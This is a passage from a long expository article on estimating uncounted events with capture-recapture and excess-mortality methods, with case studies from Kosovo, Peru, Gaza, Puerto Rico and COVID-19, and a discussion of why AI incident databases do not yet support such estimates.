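| Dependence allowed between | Deaths on no list | Total, with 95% interval |
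|---|---|---|
| No lists | 147 | 8,222 (8,208–8,236) |
| Registry and health centres | 382 | 8,457 (8,422–8,493) |
| The same, plus health centres and churches | 552 | 8,627 (8,560–8,695) |
| All three pairs | 908 | 8,983 (8,748–9,218) |

None of these intervals overlap, so at least three of the four must be wrong. The model with no dependence fits the data very badly and has the narrowest interval. Carter and colleagues did not choose a single model, but concluded that between 5% and 10% of deaths did not appear in any source.

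Merging two linked lists into one is a simpler remedy. The registry and health centres together recorded 6,696 deaths and the churches recorded 6,621, and 5,242 deaths appeared in both sets of records. The two-list formula gives 8,457, the same as the second row of the table. This accounts for the link between the two official sources but still assumes that church records are independent of them.

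### What the data cannot settle

In the three-list example, the data don't show whether the odds ratio of 3 also holds for incidents that the regulator missed. A ratio of 1 among those incidents would mean 60 unseen incidents and a total of 280, while a ratio of 6 would mean 360 unseen and a total of 580. The seven observed counts would be the same in both cases, so a larger sample wouldn't show which ratio is right.

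Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that any estimate of the total needs an assumption linking the cases on the lists to the cases on none, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Adding lists makes the assumption harder to judge. A researcher with two lists has to ask whether they are independent, but one with four has to ask whether certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and few people could say if that is plausible. They argue that where no assumption can be justified, "no estimate of the population size should be produced".

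Differences between individual cases cause the same difficulty even when no list influences another. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that reasonable models can predict essentially identical data from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives worked examples. In one, biologists trap animals six times, and every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. Two different patterns of catchability produce exactly the same expected data, but one implies 15 unseen animals for every 100 seen and the other implies 22. In a second example, with five rounds of trapping, two models produce nearly identical data but imply 83 and 156 unseen animals.

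A lower bound needs weaker assumptions than a single best estimate. The statistician Anne Chao derived one from the number of cases on exactly one list, *f*₁, and on exactly two, *f*₂. Cases that reached only one list are the most like those that reached none, so a large *f*₁ relative to *f*₂ suggests that many are missing. With *T* lists:

unseen cases ≥ ((*T* − 1) / *T*) × *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

In the three-list example, 150 incidents are on exactly one list and 60 are on exactly two. The formula gives (2/3) × 150² / 120 = 125 unseen incidents, so the total is at least 345. For Link's two examples, the formula gives lower bounds of 10 and 25 unseen animals per 100 seen. Both bounds are correct but well below the possible true values.

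The bound allows some cases to be much easier to find than others. Copying between lists generally lowers it, so it still doesn't exceed the true total. It can be too high if being on one list makes a case less likely to appear on another. It also assumes that the lists have similar reach. In the original two-list example it gives 250, which is slightly too high if the lists are independent and the true total is 240.

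### Kosovo: an estimate and a later list of names

War deaths provide some of the best tests of the method, because governments and armed groups often have reasons to hide killings and researchers sometimes identify the victims years later.

Ball, Betts and colleagues (2002) compared four lists of victims in *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo March–June 1999*, a report for the international tribunal on the former Yugoslavia. Three lists came from interviews by the American Bar Association and its partners, by Human Rights Watch, and by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The fourth came from exhumations. About 10,000 reports of named victims referred to 4,400 different people. The researchers estimated that 10,356 Kosovar Albanians had been killed, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122. If that estimate is right, more than half of the victims were missing from all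 four lists.

The Humanitarian Law Center in Belgrade and its partner organization in Kosovo later investigated the deaths one by one. By 2014 their database, the Kosovo Memory Book, named 13,517 people who, between 1998 and 2000, were killed, went missing or died because of the war. For the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Krüger and Ball checked it against ten other databases in *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (2014). They thought it very unlikely to be missing more than "a few tens" of deaths. Ball had also led the 2002 study. The official *Preliminary List of Persons Killed, Persons Forcibly Disappeared and Persons Who Died* (July 2026), from the Institute for Crimes Committed During the War in Kosovo, has a similar total of 13,227 cases, with 178 more under verification.

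The Memory Book lists 9,790 violent deaths for the months covered by the 2002 estimate. In *A Triumph of Remembering*, Spagat (2014) noted that this total falls within the estimate's interval and considered the agreement excellent. However, the 9,790 include Serbs, Roma, soldiers and police, while the 2002 estimate covers only Kosovar Albanians, whom the study describes in one place as civilians.

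The Humanitarian Law Center's *Killed and missing in relation to the war in Kosovo* (2015) allows a closer comparison because it breaks down the deaths from March 20 to June 14, 1999. Its municipal figures add up to about 8,300 Albanians killed or missing in Kosovo, of whom about 7,100 were civilians. Its dates differ from those of the 2002 estimate by only about a week, in which few people died. The 2002 estimate was therefore about 25% too high if it includes Albanian fighters, and about 45% too high if it covers only civilians. Both counts are below the estimate's 95% interval.

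False records may explain part of this. The 2002 lists date from soon after the war, and the Memory Book's researchers later rejected 3,258 reported deaths. More than 1,300 of these people turned out to be alive. Spagat expected false records to make the 2002 estimate somewhat high, since each one adds more than one death to it.

The choice of assumption affected the estimate even more. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues reanalysed the same 4,400 names. Using only the Human Rights Watch and American Bar Association lists, which had 685 and 1,528 names with 108 on both, the two-list formula gives a total of 685 × 1,528 / 108 = 9,691. The 95% interval, 8,074 to 11,308, includes the later count of 8,300 Albanians. Using all four lists and assuming no highest-order interaction, they got 16,941, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579. The original study made the same assumption but fitted simpler models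 to separate regions and periods.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues thought that any dependence between the two interview lists was probably positive. A θ of about 1.4 would raise their estimate to 12,942, even further above the later count. Knowing the usual direction of the bias therefore didn't help here, perhaps because false records pushed the estimate the other way. Even so, the 2002 estimate was much closer to the later count than the 4,400 names, which amounted to only about half of the Albanian dead.

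### Peru: a dispute over who did the killing

Peru's truth commission used capture-recapture in 2003 to estimate deaths in the 1980–2000 conflict between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. According to HRDAG's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, analysts combined the commission's records with five other databases and made separate estimates by place and perpetrator. They estimated a total of about 69,000 deaths (95% interval 61,007 to 77,552) from about 25,000 documented deaths. The estimate also changed which side appeared to have killed the most people, from the state in the raw records to the Shining Path.

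Sources other than the commission had recorded few killings by the Shining Path, so there was little overlap from which to estimate them. The analysts instead estimated the deaths for several perpetrators together and subtracted the estimate for the others. This gets around the shortage of data, but any error in either estimate carries over into the difference, which can even be negative.

Pooling the victims of different perpetrators can also bias the estimate. Suppose the commission was especially good at finding victims of the Shining Path, and human rights groups at finding victims of the state. The lists would then overlap less than if each list had been equally likely to include any victim, and the pooled estimate would be too high.

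In *Capturing correctly* (2019), Rendon argued that the indirect method had distorted the results. Using the standard direct method, Rendon estimated a total of about 48,000 killings and attributed a much larger share of them to the state. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, two of the original analysts, replied that Rendon's analysis was technically unsound and its conclusions untenable, and defended the indirect method with new data.

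The new data supported their case less than they suggested. With those data, the estimate of killings by the Shining Path was 17,687, close to the direct estimate of 18,341 and far below the 31,331 from the indirect method. The commission's figure for the Shining Path therefore looks too high, and its conclusion about who killed the most people is doubtful. But Peru has no near-complete list of names like Kosovo's that could settle the total. Both sides agree that only a fraction of the deaths were documented, about half by the lower estimate and little more than a third by the higher one.

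### Gaza, Sudan and the Mediterranean

The destruction of Gaza's health system was the main obstacle to counting deaths there. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine et al., 2025) compared three lists of deaths from October 7, 2023 to June 30, 2024: the health ministry's hospital records, a ministry online survey in which people reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. It estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, or 59% of the estimate.

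The Gaza Mortality Survey later estimated violent deaths by interviewing 2,000 households, a method that doesn't depend on overlapping lists. Its estimate was 75,200 deaths up to January 5, 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count at the time was about 45,800, or 61% of the survey's estimate. The survey covers six more months than the capture-recapture study, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the ministry's count fell short of both by almost the same proportion. This is good evidence for the earlier estimate, though weaker than a list of names would be.

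In *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, Dahab, Abdelmagid and colleagues (2019) estimated how many people died in the protests that began in December 2018. The government had confirmed 29 deaths. Three lists kept by Sudanese activists and doctors contained 104 between them by April 9, 2019, and the researchers estimated a total of about 117. Most of the increase over the official figure came from merging the lists, and the statistical model added only about 13 deaths.

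With so few cases, the choice of model makes a large difference. Up to the end of February, the period when all three lists were available, 69 deaths were on at least one list. Eight log-linear models produced estimates of between 1 and 16 deaths missing from all three. The average, weighted by how well each model fitted the data, was 6, with an interval of 2 to 31. Two of the lists drew partly on social media, so they were probably not independent. The researchers also warned that all three might have missed deaths in small towns and outlying regions.

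*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates both how many deadly incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in each. The Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's migration agency, recorded 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 people dead or missing on this route from 2014 to 2025. The study's 95% intervals for the true totals are 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. On these estimates, the database contains 53–72% of the incidents but 62–81% of the deaths, because incidents that killed more people were more likely to be recorded. Multiplying the number of unrecorded incidents by the average death toll of recorded ones would therefore overestimate the unrecorded deaths.

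Because Zens and Sigman did not have separate lists, they sorted the sources cited for each incident into four groups (international organizations, governments, charities and the media) and treated each group as a list. Their model allows the lists to depend on one another and reporting to change over time. For example, media reports were the strongest source in 2014 and 2015, but international organizations later overtook them.

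The model cannot fully correct for sources that the database's staff did not record. If they learned of a shipwreck from a UN agency, they may not have recorded that a newspaper also covered it. The lists would then appear to overlap less than they do, which would tend to make the estimate too high. The researchers repeated the analysis with three groups of sources and with five, but regrouping cannot restore the missing sources.

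## Why AI incident databases do not yet support a capture-recapture estimate

The AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD's AIM are three incomplete lists of AI incidents. Their overlap might show how many incidents are missing from all three, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate. The closest work may be *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions AI agents took that were missing from their logs. Because the test system also kept a complete count that the estimates didn't use, the study shows how often the method works and how it fails.

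### The missing overlap

Allmendinger and colleagues have already done much of the record matching that a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents would need. They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They removed AIM events in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They then used a language model to compare similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other and identify which ones described the same incident. This left 9,001 distinct incidents, of which 2,872 were in the AIID, the AIAAIC or both, and 6,129 were only in the AIM.

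Suppose we treat the AIID and the AIAAIC as one list and the AIM as the other. Let *s* be the share of the 2,872 incidents that the AIM also recorded. The two-list formula then becomes:

total = 2,872 + 6,129 / *s*

If the AIM had recorded all 2,872, *s* would be 1 and the estimate would be 9,001, with no incidents missing. The estimate would be 15,130 if it had recorded half of them and 27,388 if it had recorded a quarter. The published totals can't be used to tell which estimate is closest, because an incident in both sources is counted only as one of the 2,872.

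Subtracting one study's total from another's doesn't reliably measure the overlap either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 7,027 AIM entries, 898 more than Allmendinger and colleagues' total of 6,129. But the two studies collected their data at different times, and only Allmendinger and colleagues removed AIM events without actual harm.

The number of incidents that appear in more than one database is also missing for narrower topics. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They excluded duplicates, so these figures don't show the overlap. Most researchers have good reason to discard duplicates, but capture-recapture depends on them. A merged collection would need to record every database that listed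 each incident.

### Errors in both directions

Even if someone published *s*, the estimate would not be reliable. All three databases depend heavily on the news, so they are likely to record the same widely reported incidents and will probably all miss those that no journalist covers. The AIID also draws on the AIAAIC, which had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AIID as of May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

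Theodoro's main experiment shows how far a shared weakness can bias a two-list estimate. Two logs recorded the actions of AI agents, and partway through each run Theodoro shut down the relays that carried both logs, so they lost many of the same actions. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and the two-list estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

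Adding a third record, of what had changed in the system by the end of the run, raised that to 269. (Theodoro excluded 23 other runs, mostly because of timing problems. Counting all of those as failures would make it 269 of 300.) The third record helped because it didn't pass through the relays. A third incident database built from news articles doesn't help in this way, because it misses much of what the first two miss.

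Other errors make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. One is that databases divide events differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses disinformation campaigns that contain many separate harms. The AIID has one entry for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. If one database lists a campaign once and another lists ten of its deepfakes separately, at least nine of the ten will have no match.

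A single entry can also cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count the harmful conversations described in 12 AIID entries about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, and the model gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025.

When two databases list the same event, a researcher may not recognise the match. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and the AIAAIC shared only six data fields: ID number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Even the dates can differ, because the AIM dates an event by its news coverage, while the AIID uses the date of the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date a database gave for it, in cases where they knew both. Two records of one incident could therefore fall outside their 45-day window. The model would then compare them only if they shared an article or a later check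 brought them together.

The model's instructions also included the rule "When unsure, keep records apart", because a wrong merge would erase an incident. The rule makes sense for building a collection, but every missed match inflates a capture-recapture estimate.

Matching reports of different incidents by mistake makes the estimate too low. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) presents a search method for linking new reports to related incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). If the same model of car brakes without cause on two different highways, the reports may look almost identical, and a search for similar text could wrongly treat them as one incident.

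In Theodoro's simulations, about 95% of intervals contained the true number when each action had an exact ID. When Theodoro instead matched actions by what they did, the share fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in another.

The databases also have different rules about what to include. The AIAAIC covers job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Agarwal and Nene mention an AIAAIC entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. The entry doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident, so the AIM is right to leave it out, but the formula would count it as a real incident that the AIM missed. The screening by Allmendinger and colleagues doesn't fully solve this because they applied it only to AIM events that matched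 nothing in the other two databases, so near misses could remain among the 2,872.

Journalists can also push the estimate up if one of the lists comes from companies, because a reporter gains more by exposing an incident a company left out than by repeating one it announced.

The 33 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues found in securities filings can't serve as a list of company-reported incidents, because the researchers checked the filings only for incidents already in the databases. A usable list would also include incidents that appear only in filings.

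Some of these errors can cancel each other out. In the example with 120 incidents on a company's list, 80 on a press list and 40 on both, the formula gives 240. If the lists are dependent, the true total could be 400. A researcher who also missed 16 of the 40 matches would calculate 120 × 80 / 24 = 400 and get the right total by accident. The lists alone would not show whether this had happened.

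Zens and Sigman had no separate lists of migrant deaths to compare, so they compared different types of source within one database. A researcher could try this with the AIID, which links each incident to one or more reports. But volunteers may stop adding reports once an incident has a few, which would make the overlap between sources look too small. The migrant data have the same weakness. Most of the AIID's sources would also be news outlets, so researchers would learn little from the estimate about incidents that never made the news.

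### Incidents that no list can reach

Suppose that the lists were independent, used one definition and had no matching errors. The estimate would still include only incidents that had some chance of reaching a list. If a share *u* of all incidents had no chance, then:

true total = estimate / (1 − *u*)

| Share unlistable (*u*) | Estimate from the lists | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 240 |
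| 0.1 | 240 | 267 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 480 |
| 0.9 | 240 | 2,400 |

The lists contain 120, 80 and 40 incidents in every row, so they provide no information about *u*. Longer lists of the same kind would not help. Unlike unlistable incidents, obscure ones can affect the estimate. If enough of them have a 1% chance of press coverage, a few will appear on the press list.

Concealment tends to make incidents unlistable because it can keep them off several lists at once. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects claims, and the staff who notice correct the model without telling customers. The customers don't know they have grounds to complain or sue, so journalists hear nothing and all three databases miss the case. Popchanovska and colleagues note that companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and monitoring changes in internal documents, while lawsuits and regulators' orders more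 often become public.

The AIAAIC's definition of an incident, as quoted by Agarwal and Nene, is limited to an event "that becomes public". An event that stayed secret would not count under that definition, so the AIAAIC would not have missed an incident by leaving it out.

Some concealed incidents reach a list, for instance because an employee talks to a reporter. Other incidents are unlistable even though nobody concealed them. Paeth and colleagues, for example, discuss harms spread across thousands of people that may be impossible to observe in any one person. Whether an incident is unlistable also depends on which lists are used. The insurer's error has no chance of reaching a list of lawsuits if no customer learns of it, but it could reach a list of confidential reports from employees.

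Capture-recapture gives no clear sign when every source misses a whole category. In one of Theodoro's simulations, agents took 86% of their actions through a batch command that ran many actions at once, and no log listed those actions individually. The share of intervals that contained the true number of actions fell from 95% to 76%. In nearly every trial, the estimates indicated that some actions were missing, but they also did so when there was no batch command.

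Companies may also be more likely to withhold incidents that outsiders would struggle to find. Theodoro simulated a similar pattern by making the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that one of them could not record. Only 19% of the intervals then contained the true number, and they were barely wider than before.

The AI databases don't reliably meet the conditions for treating a capture-recapture estimate as a minimum. Researchers sometimes defend such an estimate as a minimum because lists of hidden events often overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low, and incidents that could never be listed can only add to the total. This argument works if any dependence between the lists is positive overall, the records are genuine and follow one definition, and researchers have found all the matches. In Kosovo, the 2002 estimate was higher than the later count even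 though any dependence between the interview lists was probably positive.

An estimate that is too high for listable incidents can still be below the true total if enough incidents are unlistable. If the estimate is *k* times the true number of listable incidents, it is a valid minimum only when *u*, the unlistable share of all incidents, is at least 1 − 1/*k*. For example, if missed matches raise the estimate from 240 to 320, *k* is 4/3, and at least a quarter of all incidents would have to be unlistable for 320 to be a minimum. That share can't be determined from the lists. The merged count of 9,001 is a safer minimum because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the databases overlap, though it may include some duplicates and unfounded allegations.

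### A design for one narrow harm

Capture-recapture is more likely to work for a single, well-defined harm, with lists from people who learn of it in different ways. Theodoro concludes that researchers have to judge the method by how the records came about, because a bad estimate can look like a good one.

A capture-recapture estimate could reasonably start with wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial recognition match, because each case has a date, a place and a named person. It could count every arrest that police in one country made in one year because software had matched the person to an image of someone else. No published study appears to have tried this.

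| List | How a case reaches it | Cases it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator filings | A police force reports the error to an oversight body | Errors that the force hides or never looks for |
| Court cases | A lawyer challenges the match or sues over the arrest | Arrests that end in quick release or a private settlement |
| Victims' complaints | The arrested person contacts a legal aid or civil rights group | People who never learn that software was involved |
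| Insiders' reports | A police officer or an employee of the software company reports in confidence | Errors at organizations where staff fear retaliation |

For the filings to work as a list, the law would have to require reports of all such arrests. If it set a severity threshold, milder cases would have no chance of appearing in the filings. The insiders' list would be voluntary. Wei and Heim, who studied nine examples of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, consider both voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds.

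Researchers would need to wait before collecting the lists, because lawsuits can take years. In the data from Allmendinger and colleagues, a quarter of harms had a listed date more than 485 days after the harm began, so two years would be a sensible minimum wait. All four lists should still cover only arrests from the chosen year.

A separate team should compile each list without seeing the others. Each team should record every case that reaches it, even one already in the news, and note how it learned of the case. News reports should not form a fifth list, since many would be based on lawsuits or complaints.

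Under the matching rule, two records would count as the same incident if they agreed on the person, the police force and the date of arrest, allowing for errors of a few days in the date. An independent body could replace names with codes so that the teams didn't have to share names. Two reviewers would examine doubtful pairs. Researchers would then estimate the total twice, once counting each pair still in doubt as one incident and once counting it as two.

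Researchers can first test for dependence by checking the notes on how cases arrived. If many of the lawsuits began as complaints to the same legal aid group, the lawsuit and complaint lists are linked and researchers should merge them. For each pair of lists, they can then calculate the odds ratio among the arrests that appear on a third. A ratio well above 1 suggests that some cases are easier for everyone to find, while a ratio well below 1 could mean that insiders mostly report what police forces leave out. Neither result shows the ratio among arrests that appear on none of the lists, so an outside check, such as a random sample of police search records, would still be useful.

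Researchers should publish a range of totals for different degrees of dependence. Theodoro tried this on the agent logs after seeing the main results. An interval that assumed independence contained the true number in 250 of the 277 runs. Allowing for an odds ratio of up to 1.5 raised this to 271 and widened the average interval from 24 to 40 actions.

A narrow harm may also produce too few cases for a precise estimate. If two lists each had 30 arrests and shared nine, Chapman's formula would give a total of 95, with a 95% interval of 57 to 134 even if every assumption held. Combining several years would narrow the interval, but reporting could change during those years.

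Some arrests still could not appear on any list, such as when the person arrested never learns about the software, the police force files no report, and no insider speaks up. The filings and insiders' reports should at least shrink this group, because neither depends on what the victim knows. If fewer than three unlinked lists remain after the tests, or if the doubtful matches change the total by more than the width of its interval, researchers should publish only the merged count.

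## Excess over a baseline: from hidden deaths to hidden AI harm

Capture-recapture cannot count an incident that had no chance of reaching any list. Researchers can sometimes include such incidents by counting every case of an outcome, such as death, whatever its cause. If a man has a heart attack after a hurricane and dies because no ambulance can reach him, his doctor may never connect the death with the storm, but the death register still includes it.

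The excess is the number of events observed minus the baseline, which is the number expected without the suspected cause. Suppose a city registers 1,150 deaths in a month that would normally have had 1,000, and officials blame a heatwave for 20 of them. The excess is 150, so the officials have missed about 130 heatwave deaths, if nothing else changed the total that month.

The method can work despite concealment because it doesn't require anyone to admit, or even know, the cause of a death. Families need a death certificate to arrange a burial or settle an estate, so a good register includes nearly every death. Records of causes are much less complete. In *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023, and that meaningful information on the cause exists for only about 12 million of them.

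The drawback is that an excess gives a total without identifying individual cases. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) gives the example of a heart attack victim who died during a shortage of ambulance drivers. He might have died anyway, and the statistics can't show whether he would have. An excess therefore can't be used to add entries to an incident database or to show what caused a particular death.

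### How researchers build a baseline

Nobody can observe the expected number of deaths, so researchers estimate it from earlier years. The simplest baseline is an average, but it has to allow for the season. In Puerto Rico between 2010 and 2016, the average December had 2,664 deaths and the average September had 2,373. Using the September average as the baseline for December would show 291 excess deaths in an ordinary year.

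Death rates also drift over the years, and populations grow, shrink and age. A more careful baseline divides people into groups by age and sex and adds up the deaths expected in each:

expected deaths = sum over all groups of (people in the group × the group's usual death rate at that time of year)

Migration changes the number of people in each age group. Suppose a town has 9,000 people under 65, who die at a rate of 2 per 1,000 a year, and 1,000 older people, who die at a rate of 50 per 1,000. (These figures are invented.) We would expect 18 + 50 = 68 deaths a year. If 1,000 of the younger people leave, the expected number falls only to 66. If 500 of the older people leave instead, it falls to 43. A researcher who doesn't know that people have left will set the baseline too high and underestimate the excess.

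Researchers can check a baseline by applying it to a period when the true excess must be zero. Spagat and van Weezel did this for the months before Hurricane Maria, and call it a placebo test. From January to August 2017, Puerto Rico registered 88 more deaths than the 2010–16 averages for those months. But January was 302 above its average, even though there was no hurricane that month. An excess of 300 in a single month is therefore weak evidence of hurricane deaths in Puerto Rico. The excesses in September and October 2017 were larger, at more than 550 each.

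### Hurricane Maria: 64, 2,975 or 4,645 deaths

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and by December the official death toll was 64. The toll included only deaths recorded as "hurricane-related", according to *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* that the Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm each one. This meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner to see it, while the island's roads were damaged.

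Doctors also had reasons not to mention the storm. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* reports interviews with 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths. Most doctors had no formal training in filling out death certificates. Some interviewees were reluctant to link a death to the hurricane because the judgement was subjective and they worried about liability.

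In August 2018 the governor raised the official toll to 2,975 (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018). The figure came from the George Washington University study, which the government had commissioned. The researchers later published it as *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018). They fitted a regression to monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for trend, season, age, sex and each municipality's level of development. They compared its predictions with all deaths registered from September 2017 to February 2018.

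Other researchers used the same register with simpler baselines. Spagat and van Weezel compared months in 2017 with the same months in 2010–16. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared the six months after the storm with the same dates a year earlier. Kishore and colleagues did not have the register's figures for the months after the hurricane, so they surveyed households.

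| Study | Period | Baseline | Excess deaths, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spagat and van Weezel | September–October 2017 | Same months in 2010–16 | 910 (440–1,390) |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, census version | September 2017–February 2018 | Regression, using census population estimates | 1,191 (836–1,544) |
| Cowan and colleagues | September 13, 2017–March 31, 2018 | Same dates a year earlier | 1,650 (none given) |
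| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, displacement version | September 2017–February 2018 | Regression, allowing for people who left | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) |
| Kishore and colleagues | September 20–December 31, 2017 | Official death rate in 2016 | 4,645 (793–8,498) |

Even the lowest of these estimates is 14 times the official 64.

The figures of 1,191 and 2,975 excess deaths use the same registered deaths and differ only in the baseline. George Washington University's report estimates that the island's population fell by about 8%, from 3.33 million in mid-September to 3.05 million in mid-February. A smaller population lowers the number of expected deaths, so the same number of registered deaths implies a larger excess. The two intervals don't overlap because neither includes the uncertainty about how many people left.

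The researchers preferred 2,975, but emigration alone doesn't seem to explain a gap of 1,784 deaths. Puerto Rico averaged about 14,900 deaths over those six calendar months in 2010–16, and 8% of that is about 1,190. The real effect of emigration should be smaller, because people left gradually and were mostly young. In the survey by Kishore and colleagues, those who left their households and did not return had a median age of 25. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from other differences between the two baselines, and 2,975 may be too high.

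There is also evidence in the other direction. Cowan and colleagues cite a review of published estimates that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths after allowing for displacement. Puerto Rico's register also doesn't include people who fled to the US mainland and died there. The University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* describes research that found excess deaths among those who fled, mostly people aged 65 and over.

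The survey's estimate is the highest and by far the least precise. The 3,299 households surveyed had 9,522 members, of whom 38 died between the hurricane and the end of the year. At the 2016 death rate, about 23 would have died. The estimate of 4,645 rests on about 15 additional deaths in the sample, each representing roughly 320 deaths on the island. If the interviewers had recorded 28 deaths instead of 38, the estimate would have been about 1,450.

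The survey also seems to have undercounted deaths from before the storm. Households reported only 18 deaths between January 1 and September 19, 2017, although about 55 would be normal for a sample of this size. Families may have forgotten some earlier deaths, or remembered them as happening after the storm, which would make the estimated excess too high. The survey also missed the deaths of people who lived alone, because nobody was left to interview. Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this, which raised their estimate to 5,740. The true excess was probably lower, since the register recorded 1,531 more deaths from September to December than the 2010–16 average.

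A government can withhold a death register even if it can't easily keep deaths out of it. Puerto Rico's vital statistics office stopped releasing data and did not answer emails, according to Spagat and van Weezel. The figures came out through the Puerto Rico Institute of Statistics, a watchdog agency.

### COVID-19 and disagreements over the baseline

Epidemics can leave a similar gap between official and estimated deaths. *Excess mortality in the United States during the first three months of the COVID-19 pandemic* cites the 2014–15 outbreak in Puerto Rico of chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The official toll was 31 deaths, and the estimated excess was 1,310.

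In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. Countries had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO, equal to 37% of the estimated excess.

Only 100 countries had national monthly death counts. The researchers predicted deaths elsewhere from partial records or from other data, such as the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive and average temperature. For India, they scaled up records from 17 of the 36 states and territories. They estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there (interval 3.31 to 6.45 million), almost a third of the global excess.

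The baseline matters even where deaths are well recorded. The WHO's first estimate for Germany was 195,000 excess deaths. To correct for supposed gaps in the records, analysts had scaled up the German totals for 2016 to 2018 but not for 2019, so deaths appeared to dip just before the pandemic. Their model's flexible curve followed the dip downwards, which made the expected number of deaths too low. With unadjusted data and a straight trend line, the estimate fell to 122,000, well below the original interval of 161,000 to 229,000.

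A similar revision raised the estimate for Sweden from 11,300 to 13,400. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a rival global study, combined six baseline models to avoid relying on any one. It gave more weight to the models that best predicted deaths in data held back from the fitting.

Small errors in a baseline matter a lot because an excess is usually a small difference between two large numbers. The world had about 8% more deaths than expected in 2020. If the baseline were 1% too low, that error would account for an eighth of the excess.

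An excess includes people who died because hospitals were full and subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those from influenza, so it is also not a count of hidden COVID-19 deaths. In France, the excess was smaller than the number of reported COVID-19 deaths. The WHO's 2026 update estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. In 2020 there was nearly one additional death for every reported one, and by 2023 there were about nine. The WHO attributes the later gap largely to countries testing less. A multiplier based on 2020 would therefore have badly underestimated excess deaths in 2023.

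Where there is no working register, researchers can combine the excess method with capture-recapture. For *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings* (2024), AbuKoura, Checchi and colleagues asked three groups of local informants in each of two communities to list everyone they knew who had died. They used these lists to estimate total deaths before and during the pandemic. In the village of Abu Haraz, they estimated 109 deaths in just over two years before the pandemic and 256 in less than one year during it, a 5.5-fold rise in the daily death rate. The interval for the estimate of 256 runs from 117 to 1,326.

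In the city of El Obeid, the estimated rate rose 1.6-fold, but the intervals are wide enough to include no rise. Informants may also have forgotten older deaths, which would exaggerate the increase in both places. They recalled so few deaths from 2017 that the researchers left out that year.

### Reported counts that vary too little

Researchers can sometimes spot a bad count without a baseline. In *Underdispersion*, Kobak looked for countries whose reported COVID-19 numbers barely moved from day to day. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A country averaging 100 deaths a day would then have a standard deviation of about 10. Real counts usually vary more than this, because epidemics grow and shrink and offices close at weekends, so counts that vary much less are suspicious.

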